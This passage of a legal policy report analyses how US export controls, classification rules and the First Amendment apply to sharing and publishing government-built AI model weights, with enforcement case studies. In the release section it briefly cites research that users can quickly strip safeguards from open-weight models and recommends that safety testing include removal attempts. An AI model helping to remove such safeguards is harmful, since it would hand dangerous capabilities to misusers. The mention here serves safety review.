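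The ITAR's definition of public domain also refers only to "information", while the EAR's exclusion covers software as well. DDTC could therefore argue that weights that function as software cannot enter the public domain. That argument is probably wrong, because the ITAR's definition of technical data includes such software but excludes public-domain information. Still, the possibility that DDTC would make it is another reason to get approval before publishing anything that is on the Munitions List.

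In the State Department's view, controlled data stays controlled if someone publishes it without approval. Otherwise, a company could escape the license requirement by violating it. In 2015, the department proposed adding this rule to the definition of public domain and described the change as a clarification of existing law. It left the change out of its 2016 revision, so the text still does not directly address unauthorized releases. Someone who found unapproved technical data in a public library could reasonably argue that the entry for libraries has no approval requirement, but the person who put the data there would have a much weaker case.

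### Releasing the science model

The scientists who built the model usually cannot publish it on their own authority. The laboratory's operating contract and the Energy Department's internal orders determine who approves a release. The contractor's release office normally coordinates the review, and the department's program office and patent lawyers may have to agree. For the science model, the process would look roughly like this:

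1. The laboratory confirms that it has the right to publish everything it used. A company that agreed to a copy for Japan has not necessarily agreed to publication.
2. Classification reviewers check whether the weights contain classified information or can produce it. They also test for Restricted Data.
3. Export control staff compare the model with both control lists. If part of it is on the Munitions List, the laboratory removes that part or gets approval to release it. A match on the Commerce Control List does not prevent publication under the EAR, but the department can still refuse to release the item.
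4. Safety testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon.
5. An authorized official approves a specific version in writing, and the laboratory publishes exactly that version.

The safety tests should include attempts to remove the model's safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research showing that users can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. The laboratory should not count on another agency to catch what it misses. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models.

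The legal effect of the release depends on what is in the file.

| Content of the file | The day before release | The day after release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights (EAR99) | Subject to the EAR, but no license needed for Japan | Not subject to the EAR |
| Composites module | May need a license or exception for Japan | Not subject to the EAR |
| Radar tool on the Munitions List | Needs approval or an exemption for any foreign recipient | In the public domain if the responsible agency approved the release, and otherwise still controlled |
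| Classified information | Needs disclosure approval | Still classified |

A Chinese military laboratory could download the science model the day after an ordinary release, and the American laboratory would not have violated any rules. The rules on military users and weapons programs would no longer apply to the weights. They would still apply to unpublished material, including training code, internal versions and technical advice. US persons still could not knowingly help a foreign chemical weapons program use the model.

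If the reviewers made a mistake, the consequences depend on which rules they misapplied. An error about the Commerce Control List hardly matters. Even if they classified the composites module as EAR99 when it belonged under a listed entry, the module is outside the EAR because it is published.

An error about the Munitions List is far more serious. The contractor may have sent technical data to every country with internet access, including those under a US arms embargo. The ITAR require prompt notice to DDTC of any transfer to an embargoed country. The contractor's best defense would be written approval that names the tool. If the Energy Department was the responsible agency, its approval arguably puts the tool in the public domain even though the reviewers misjudged it, but if the Defense Department was responsible, Energy's approval may not help.

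Classified information stays classified after an accidental release, because Executive Order 13526 does not treat an unauthorized disclosure as declassification. The laboratory would take the file down and report the incident, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Officials might refuse to confirm which part was classified, since doing so would show everyone who has the weights where to find it.

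### Why the defense model would need declassification

The EAR's exclusion for published material covers only unclassified items, and the defense model is under the ITAR in any case. The Pentagon could approve the model's public release under § 120.34, but officials would first have to declassify any classified information in it.

Declassification would need the agreement of everyone whose secrets the model might contain, including the French government if the company trained it on French reports. Approval to share those reports with Britain would not cover publication, and a French official who trusts the UK Ministry of Defence might well refuse to let the model be published.

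Even a declassified version would probably stay on the Munitions List under the entry for battle management software. The Pentagon would therefore have to approve the release separately, normally through its Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. It could refuse, because 10 U.S.C. 130 lets the Secretary of Defense withhold certain unclassified technical data with military uses from the public. If an employee leaked the model instead, it would remain classified and a defense article.

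### Whether the First Amendment protects publication

A requirement to get government permission before publishing is a "prior restraint", which American courts treat with great suspicion. The main cases on export controls concern encryption and guns.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department decided that he needed a license, and he sued. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 that the licensing rules for encryption source code, which Commerce had since taken over, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines, and gave applicants inadequate access to the courts. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The government also relaxed its encryption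 rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case over encryption programs he wanted to post on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court accepted that the government may regulate what code does, and it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

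The dispute over gun files did not settle the question either. In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for a 3D-printed pistol. The company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, mainly because of the potential harm to national security, and did not decide whether the company was likely to win. One judge dissented, calling the government's action a prior restraint. The State Department settled in 2018, but several states challenged the settlement in court. In 2020, the government moved most of these files to Commerce's jurisdiction and created the firearm exception in § 734.7. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 2021 that courts could not review the transfer.

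Weights are harder to treat as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people write source code partly for one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position and adds that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to be pure speech and to get the strongest constitutional protection.

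Rozenshtein's argument fits the science model well, because people don't read weights to learn what the developers think. But a court could be wary of license requirements for weights without finding that the weights themselves are speech. A model can be a tool for producing speech, and a publisher may want to release weights so that other scientists can check a result. Both are reasons for some protection, though probably less than a book receives.

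*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, because the weights' First Amendment status is unclear. When the government licenses speech, courts normally expect a quick decision and prompt judicial review. In current export licensing, neither DDTC's decisions about the Munitions List nor most Commerce decisions under ECRA come with both. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to similar gaps.

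None of this would help the Energy Department if another part of the government stopped it from publishing the science model. The First Amendment limits what the government can do to private speakers but does not give one agency rights against another or against the president. The contractor that runs the laboratory is private, but it builds the model with government money under a contract that can restrict publication. Its scientists could claim protection for their independent work, but not a right to release the department's model.

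A company such as Arcee AI would have a better First Amendment claim if it published its own model. For a joint model, it might have given up the right to decide on publication by agreeing to a government review. The Japanese institute would have a weak claim, because foreign organizations abroad generally have no First Amendment rights.

### What controls can do after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The law leads to much the same conclusion, because the EAR no longer controls weights once they are published. The decision to publish is therefore the last reliable chokepoint for a government-built model.

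Export controls could also target computer chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s because people could easily copy it. The paper recommends moving controls to hardware, which is physical and easier to trace. The November 2026 rule on data centers is one example of this approach.

Chip controls are much better at limiting training than at stopping someone from running a finished model. Trinity Large's weights would fit on ten H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and sixteen would leave some memory free for the computation. A foreign ministry could therefore run a published model of that size on two ordinary eight-chip servers, far below the data center rule's limit of roughly 760 H100s.

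Some critics doubt that export controls can slow the spread of AI at all. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that chip controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper open models and give them away. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's figures leave out people who buy directly from American companies, and they cannot establish that export controls caused the shift. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the June order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response. The order may have influenced the marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier.

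Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. That could work when a company hosts the model, but not when a user runs the weights privately.

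Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a bad idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This position seems the most useful for an agency, which can test a model and remove dangerous material before anyone downloads it.

The benefit of withholding a model depends on what else is available. Uren cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Withholding a general model would therefore achieve little if stronger ones can already be downloaded. The agency could gain more by withholding a model trained on unique federal data, because a foreign developer may have no way to reproduce it.

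### Current proposals on open-weight models

The Trump administration has generally favored American open-weight models and been more hostile to Chinese ones. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the United States should not put export controls on American open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In July 2026, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations.

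More than 230 companies and organizations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, as Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A listing would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but the company's published weights would remain available and it could still download the science model.

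A draft Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on the final wording, the government could use that power to stop a company from publishing weights. By contrast, a separate bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

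Outside Congress, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights in October. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Commerce might be able to restrict publication without a new law by adding an exception for powerful weights to § 734.7, as it did for gun files. ECRA would let it add the exception without first asking for public comments. Unlike a private developer, the Energy Department could not challenge that exception under the First Amendment, so it would have to persuade Commerce or the White House to let it publish.

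## What the receiving government may do with the system afterwards

US export controls continue to apply after a system leaves the country. Under the EAR, the Japanese institute makes a "reexport" if it sends the science model to another country, and an "in-country transfer" if it gives the model to a new user in Japan or puts it to a new use there. The ITAR have similar rules for the defense model. Both recipients might therefore need US permission for what they do entirely outside the United States.

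The rules can also change after delivery. The science model is EAR99, so the institute could share it with most recipients without a license. If Commerce later added such models to its control list, the institute might need a license for any further transfer, even though the original export needed none. It could generally keep using its copy.

### Conditions on the British and Japanese copies

Section 126.4(f), in the eCFR, requires DDTC's approval for a change to a user or purpose that the section does not authorize. This requirement would apply if the Pentagon gave Britain the defense model as security cooperation or under an international agreement. Paragraph (a)(7) exempts items that an agency exports for its own official use or through an assistance or sales program, as long as the program's terms govern them. If Britain bought the model through Foreign Military Sales, it would therefore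 seek consent under the sales agreement instead of applying to DDTC.

The Arms Export Control Act makes a similar promise a condition of buying American arms. govinfo's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* shows that a country can violate its agreement by transferring an article without the president's consent to anyone who is not its "officer, employee, or agent." Letting such a person use the article, or failing to keep it secure, can also violate the agreement. The Foreign Assistance Act also requires recipients of free defense articles to promise to seek consent.

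The restriction on use matters for AI because it covers hosted access. If the British ministry kept the weights on its own servers but gave French officers accounts, it would be permitting them to use the model, and it could not rely on the argument that hosted access is not an export.

According to the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, exports of classified articles generally require a signed certificate, Form DSP-83, in which the recipient promises not to pass the item on without the State Department's written approval. Exports under the AUKUS exemption do not need this form. For physical shipments, the exporter must also put a warning on the invoice that the restrictions still apply after the recipient incorporates the item into something else. A company that sends weights over a network should put the same warning in its contract.

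The Japanese institute would face few limits on sharing the EAR99 model, apart from the rules on embargoed countries, barred recipients and prohibited uses. If it also received the composites module under License Exception GOV, the limits would depend on which part of GOV the laboratory used:

- **Paragraph (c), cooperating governments:** The institute could send the module to a British government laboratory for official use in Britain, because this part of GOV also covers reexports. It could not use this part to give the module to a Japanese carmaker.
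- **Paragraph (b)(2)(iii), contractors supporting a government program:** The eCFR requires any necessary authorization before the institute resells or transfers the module. There are exceptions for certain transfers under US arms and aid laws, and for items that someone has destroyed beyond restoration. Deleting one copy would not be enough if there were backups.
- **Paragraph (b)(2)(iv), a written directive:** This paragraph has no special conditions on later transfers, so the ordinary reexport rules apply. The Energy Department could add its own conditions to the directive.

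### Contractors and foreign employees

If the British ministry hires a software company to maintain the defense model, the company might count as the ministry's agent under the Arms Export Control Act. DDTC could still treat it as a new end user, so the safest course is to name the company in the original approval or agreement.

If the contractor is an Authorized User, the AUKUS exemption might cover the transfer. The ITAR generally let a recipient rely on an exemption that explicitly authorizes a retransfer. However, Section 126.4(f) requires "a license or other approval", and the ITAR usually distinguish exemptions from licenses and other approvals. The ministry should ask DDTC before using the AUKUS exemption to pass on a copy it received under Section 126.4.

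Under the EAR, the Japanese institute makes a "deemed reexport" to another country if it shows controlled technology or source code to an employee from that country. For the EAR99 model, the institute would not need a license to do this if it could send the same material to that country without one.

The composites module is more restricted, but the institute could still share its source code with many foreign employees. Section 734.20 allows releases to regular employees who are nationals only of certain close US partners. It also allows releases to other regular employees if the institute has procedures to prevent diversion and, for example, the employee has a Japanese security clearance.

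If an employee has no clearance, the institute can screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel or business relationships. Chinese nationality alone would not make an engineer ineligible, but a salary from a Chinese company would create a presumption of risk. A regular employee must generally have a position lasting at least a year, so a six-month visiting researcher would probably not qualify.

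The ITAR have a comparable exemption for foreign employees in § 126.18 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), but it covers only unclassified articles. The British ministry would therefore need specific permission to give a third-country employee access to the classified defense model.

### Passing the system to another ally

Britain would generally need American consent to give the defense model to France. The Arms Export Control Act prohibits the president from consenting unless the United States would itself transfer the model to France. The agencies whose secrets are in the model would also have to approve the disclosure. The AUKUS exemption could make a transfer to Australia easier, though the same doubt applies to copies Britain received under Section 126.4.

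A limited exception covers US components that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own defense article. The manufacturer's government can send that article to the government of a NATO country, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea without prior approval if it notifies DDTC within 30 days and meets other conditions. The exception does not cover significant military equipment, so Britain could not use it for the defense model while it was classified.

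Japan could send the EAR99 science model to a German research institute without a license, and probably to a Brazilian one too.

### Fine-tuning the model

The receiving government will probably want to fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data. The new version contains the American weights in altered form, along with the results of foreign work.

The integration rule in the Code of Federal Regulations would fairly clearly require the British ministry to get American permission before sharing a version of the defense model that it had fine-tuned on British military data, even though that version also contained British secrets. Some European manufacturers advertise "ITAR-free" products because they want to avoid this kind of restriction.

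The EAR are less clear because they do not specify how much further training makes an American model foreign. BIS could treat a fine-tuned science model as a modified US-origin item, which would leave all of it under the EAR. BIS could also treat it as a foreign-made item that contains American content, and the EAR might then apply only if there was enough of that content.

The rescinded rule for foreign-made models under 4E091 expressly covered fine-tuned or compressed models, which suggests that BIS did not think fine-tuning should free a model from control. No current provision replaces the rule.

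Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. The institute would have a better argument that an adapter is its own work, because an adapter contains none of the original weights. The institute could perhaps send the adapter to a German partner without sending an American item, but the partner would still need a copy of the original model to use it.

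### Training a smaller model on the answers

If the institute used distillation instead, the smaller "student" model would have its own weights, so it would be less likely than a fine-tuned version to remain under US export controls.

BIS's guidance on US content provides some support for this view. Under that guidance, American technology and source code used to design or produce foreign software do not count as part of that software. If the student is software, its developer can argue that the American model was only a production tool. But the rule for foreign technology also covers technology "drawn from" controlled US technology. If weights are technology, BIS might argue that the student's weights fit that description.

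The EAR's foreign direct product rules could also cover some student models. A student of the composites module might fall under them if it matched an entry on the control list and the institute sent it to a country such as China. An ordinary student of the EAR99 model would not be covered merely because of how the institute trained it. BIS has not explained whether training a model on another model's answers makes it a direct product.

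Distilling the defense model would be riskier. Its answers could contain classified information or technical data, which the student model might learn to reproduce. Britain would also need to check whether its agreement allowed distillation. The United States should prohibit unauthorized distillation in the agreement, since the regulations may not cover every student model.

### How much American content is enough

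Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR exclude foreign-made items if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of their value. The limit is generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for countries under the strictest controls, such as Cuba. Several types of content have no minimum, so an item containing any amount of them remains subject to the EAR.

Only content that would need a license for the destination counts. Suppose a Japanese company sells a $100 million software system that includes American weights worth $40 million. Assume the weights are also treated as software and no special rule applies.

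| Destination and status of the weights | Controlled content | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, and the weights need a license there | $40m / $100m = 40% | 25% | Subject to the EAR |
| Germany, and the weights are EAR99 and need no license there | $0 / $100m = 0% | 25% | Not subject to the EAR |
| Cuba, and the weights are EAR99 but need a license there | $40m / $100m = 40% | 10% | Subject to the EAR |

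If the controlled weights are worth $40 million, the whole system would need to be worth at least $160 million to stay within the 25 percent limit, or $400 million to stay within the 10 percent limit. The seller cannot rely on this calculation to export the American weights separately.

The weights do not become controlled content for this calculation just because part 744 requires a license for a particular user or use, as the military-intelligence rule does. The EAR99 weights in the German example would still count as zero.

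Both values are hard to establish for AI. The company should normally use the market price of the American content, but the laboratory may have given the weights away, in which case the company could use comparable prices or production costs. The value of foreign software includes existing orders and estimated future sales, so 200 copies at $500,000 each would give the $100 million total.

If both the weights and the foreign product are technology, the company must send BIS a one-time report before relying on the rule. It can start relying on the rule after 30 days if BIS has not contacted it. The calculation has no obvious category for American technology inside foreign software, so a company that thinks its weights are technology but its finished system is software should ask BIS for advice.

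The ITAR have no *de minimis* threshold. If the system contained a $1 million radar tool, the tool would still be subject to the ITAR even though it made up only 1 percent of the system's value. BIS is similarly strict about some chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 controls on data centers apply to covered American chips no matter how small a part of a foreign-made product they are.

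### What the United States can do if a government breaks its promises

The United States can punish companies and individuals for export violations, but with foreign governments it relies mainly on inspections and control over future supplies. The Pentagon monitors government arms sales through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department checks commercial exports through Blue Lantern. BIS can also conduct checks abroad, following the host country's laws as far as possible.

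Arms sales agreements made since November 1999 must let the United States verify credible reports of unauthorized use. Verification is harder for AI than for missiles, because an inspector can count missiles and check their serial numbers but cannot prove that nobody has copied a set of weights. An agreement to share an AI system should therefore require access logs and limit where the recipient may store the weights.

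If the president or Congress formally finds a "substantial violation", the country can lose military credits, new sales and deliveries of items it has already ordered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, neither made such a finding between 1976 and the report's publication in 2012. The president can also suspend deliveries without a formal finding. President Reagan did this in 1981 after Israel used American aircraft to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but lifted the suspension about two months later.

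That dispute concerned how Israel used its aircraft. A dispute with Spain is a closer precedent for sharing a system with another country. In 2005, Spain agreed to sell Venezuela twelve military aircraft that contained American components. In January 2006, the United States refused to allow the transfer. Spain considered replacing the components, but that would have cost too much, and the sale collapsed later that year. Britain would face a similar choice if it built its own planning system around the American model and wanted to sell it.

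Commerce can impose new license requirements on EAR items. In its November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it might downgrade a country's export status or seek import restrictions if the country tolerates evasion. These measures could cost Japan far more than the science model is worth, so the United States would probably reserve them for a serious breach.

The United States could also stop supplying updates. This would have little immediate effect, because the recipient could keep using the weights and train them further. But a planning model might become much less useful within a year or two if better ones appeared. Hosted access gives the United States more control, since the provider can end it at once.

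A locked system whose license key expires every year would be a compromise. The license-key rule in § 734.19 also covers renewals, so Commerce could block renewals for software under the EAR by imposing a license requirement. The Pentagon could put a similar condition in its agreement for the defense model. However, the British ministry might refuse to rely on a planning system that Washington could disable during a crisis.

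## How the rules have been enforced on dual-use technology

The United States can fine or prosecute Americans who illegally send an AI system to a foreign government. Most published cases involve physical goods, but some involve technical files, foreign colleagues or work for the US military. These are the best guide to what might happen if someone illegally shared a government-built model.

### Maximum penalties

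| | EAR violations (under ECRA) | ITAR violations (under the Arms Export Control Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty, per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | About $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher |
| Criminal fine, per violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Prison, for individuals | Up to 20 years | Up to 20 years |
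| Loss of export rights | BIS can deny export privileges | DDTC can debar the violator |

The civil maximums date from 2025. Agencies normally raise them every January to match inflation, but the government shutdown in late 2025 left a gap in the official price data. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, agencies therefore had to keep the same amounts for 2026.

The fixed amounts matter more for AI than for most goods, because a laboratory may give a model away. If the laboratory sent the Japanese institute the composites module for free, without a license it needed, twice the price would be zero, so the maximum penalty would be $374,474 unless BIS valued the module some other way. But each upload can be a separate violation, so sending nine updates as well could raise the maximum to about $3.7 million. For ten illegal transfers of the radar tool, which is under the ITAR, the maximum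 would be about $12.7 million.

BIS considers the maximum penalty too low. David Peters, who runs its export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that ECRA's penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters (2026)).

### Mistakes, crimes and voluntary disclosure

Civil liability is strict, so an exporter can owe a penalty for an honest mistake. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reading of the Commerce Department's rules in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

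BIS reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials in February 2026. The company had moved some assembly and testing of its chip-making equipment to South Korea, and its compliance staff concluded that this work made the equipment foreign. As Miller & Chevalier explain, the staff had used a test from import law that does not appear in the EAR. BIS treated the equipment as American and imposed the statutory maximum, twice the value of the transactions. The company had moved the work to avoid losing a customer on the Entity List, so BIS probably had less sympathy for the error. A laboratory or its foreign partner could make a similar mistake by assuming that fine-tuning abroad turns an American model into a foreign one.

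A crime requires more. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "willfully", which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

BIS and DDTC may reduce a penalty if the exporter voluntarily disclosed the violation. For disclosed violations in the most serious civil cases, BIS's guidelines cap the starting point for the penalty at half the statutory maximum. Disclosure can also help an exporter avoid criminal charges. The German company Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's disclosure, cooperation and remedial work.

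Disclosure could be awkward for a laboratory contractor, because reporting a bad transfer might embarrass the Energy Department, which decides whether to renew its contract. But the contractor faces the penalty, so it should decide for itself whether to disclose.

### Foreign students on an Air Force project

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011) is the closest precedent for a foreign researcher who works on a controlled model inside the United States. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, consulted for a small company that had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices for controlling the flight of military drones.

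The contract barred foreign nationals from the work, but Roth brought in a Chinese graduate student, who gained access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student later had access to a test device built for the project. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data was controlled and that nothing from the current phase could go to China. In May 2006, Roth flew to China to give lectures, carrying a printed report, a flash drive with more reports and a laptop containing a related proposal.

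A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions.

Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the team planned to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first. The court replied that the rules cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a listed weapon. The State Department has since rewritten some of the definitions, but under the court's reasoning it would still be risky for a company building the defense model to share an early prototype with foreign engineers, even if nobody had yet connected it to a military system. The science model differs because its project is not meant to produce a weapon.

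Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but the jury still convicted Roth of exporting the proposal. By the same logic, a scientist who takes a laptop containing the radar tool to a conference in Tokyo exports the tool, even if nobody runs it there.

The appeal also clarified what "willfully" means. Roth argued that the government had to prove a defendant knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that knowing the conduct was unlawful was enough, as several other courts had already held. The Eighth Circuit had earlier approved a jury instruction that seemed to require knowledge of the list, so the question is not completely settled nationwide.

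The trial judge had told the jury that conduct was not willful if it was negligent, accidental or based on a good-faith belief that it was legal. A laboratory scientist who relied on a mistaken classification from the export control office would therefore have a good defense to criminal charges. Roth's defense was much weaker because he had ignored a warning from his export control office.

### Software that a Chinese university downloaded

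The case of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, shows how the EAR apply to software that customers download. In February 2015, Commerce put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosion simulations. The same day, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to the university would need licenses.

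Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the employees installed hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software and chip-design technology from Cadence's portals. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

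The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) valued the exports to the alias at about $45.3 million and counted 56 violations. BIS added two more because Cadence later agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a related Chinese company, and handed over software and technology that Cadence had already exported illegally.

Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95 million, but the two agencies counted some payments toward both, so the company owed just over $140 million in total. It had not voluntarily disclosed the conduct to the Justice Department and received only partial credit for cooperating.

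If the laboratory put the composites module on a private download page, it could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the foreign user started the download. But the case does not support treating hosted access as an export, because the Chinese university received copies of the software.

The Phytium transfers suggest that if the laboratory discovered it had sent the module to Japan illegally, agreeing to let the institute pass it to another organization could be a further violation. The laboratory should stop supporting that copy and get advice or authorization from BIS before agreeing to the transfer.

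### Technical data and defense contractors

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British defense company, agreed in August 2026 to pay $36 million to settle 104 alleged violations of the ITAR and the Arms Export Control Act. *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (Lester, 2026) reports that DDTC's charges covered conduct from May 2019 to March 2025 and included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China. Other charges involved technical data for Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, and defense services in France, Italy and Indonesia.

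BAE had disclosed all but one of the violations itself, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations* (2026). In those disclosures, it had identified inexperienced compliance staff, weak written procedures and poor systems for tracking which exports DDTC had authorized. DDTC did not debar the company, and suspended half of the penalty on condition that BAE spend that half on compliance. BAE must also appoint a special compliance officer and undergo an outside audit.

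The company that built the defense model could easily have the same problems. It would have to track which British staff may receive which version and whether the Pentagon's written direction covers the next update. Britain's status as a close ally would not excuse a missing authorization.

A much smaller case shows that one upload can be enough to break the rules. Vizocom, a California company, had agreed to supply the US Navy with 450 military radio antennas from a particular American manufacturer. In May 2019, an employee instead uploaded the antenna's specifications to a Chinese manufacturer's sales portal and asked for a price. Vizocom bought Chinese copies at $6 each and delivered them to the Navy under another company's name.

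The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Vizocom ICT*, issued in early 2026, charged one violation for the upload. The penalty was $374,474, the fixed maximum, which was slightly more than twice the Navy's payment of about $165,000. BIS let the company pay over five years and suspended a five-year denial of its export privileges. Working for the Navy did not protect Vizocom, since nobody in the government had asked it to send the specifications to China. The deception probably explains why BIS sought so much for a single upload.

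Misclassification can also be expensive. Keysight, an American electronics company, exported software as EAR99 that DDTC later decided was on the Munitions List. The earlier exports were therefore ITAR violations, and the company agreed to a $6.6 million penalty, according to a legal article on Mondaq. The article adds that DDTC lets an exporter continue shipping while a commodity jurisdiction request is pending, but strongly encourages treating the item as ITAR-controlled until it decides. A laboratory unsure about the radar tool should follow that advice, because it cannot recall exported weights if DDTC decides the tool is ITAR-controlled.

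Individuals can also face penalties for providing services. In 2022, the U.S. Department of State (2022) settled with Ryan Adams, Marc Baier and Daniel Gericke, who had worked in US intelligence or the military before providing hacking services to the United Arab Emirates through a company there. They had already agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges, and the State Department barred them from ITAR activities for three years. An engineer who left the defense model's team to advise a foreign military could run the same risk, even without taking any files.

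### The Super Micro prosecution

In the largest AI-related case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The servers contained advanced Nvidia chips that cannot be exported to China without a license. One defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board.

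Prosecutors allege that the group used dummy servers to fool inspectors. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows one defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies.

Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Patel reported that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027.

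On December 8, prosecutors announced a new indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the indictment adds as a defendant the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that it alleges a conspiracy involving Megaspeed. The new charges could delay the trial again.

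Investigators in a case of smuggled model weights would depend mainly on access logs, seized devices and insiders, because they would have no stickers or warehouses to watch.

### How much BIS collects

BIS penalties rose sharply in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

| Calendar year | Administrative penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
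|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

A few large cases account for most of these totals. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, BIS completed 53 administrative cases with about $108 million in penalties, including $95 million from Cadence. The other 52 averaged about $250,000. BIS also issued 455 warning letters, so most companies it catches probably never pay a fine. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year.

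The 2026 administrative total will be higher, since the Applied Materials and Bosch settlements alone come to $288 million. According to Torres Trade Law, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has said that administrative penalties had already doubled from the previous year.

### When NASA broke the rules

Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have fined a federal agency in any published case. NASA's experience in 2013 and 2014 is the best-known example of what happens instead.

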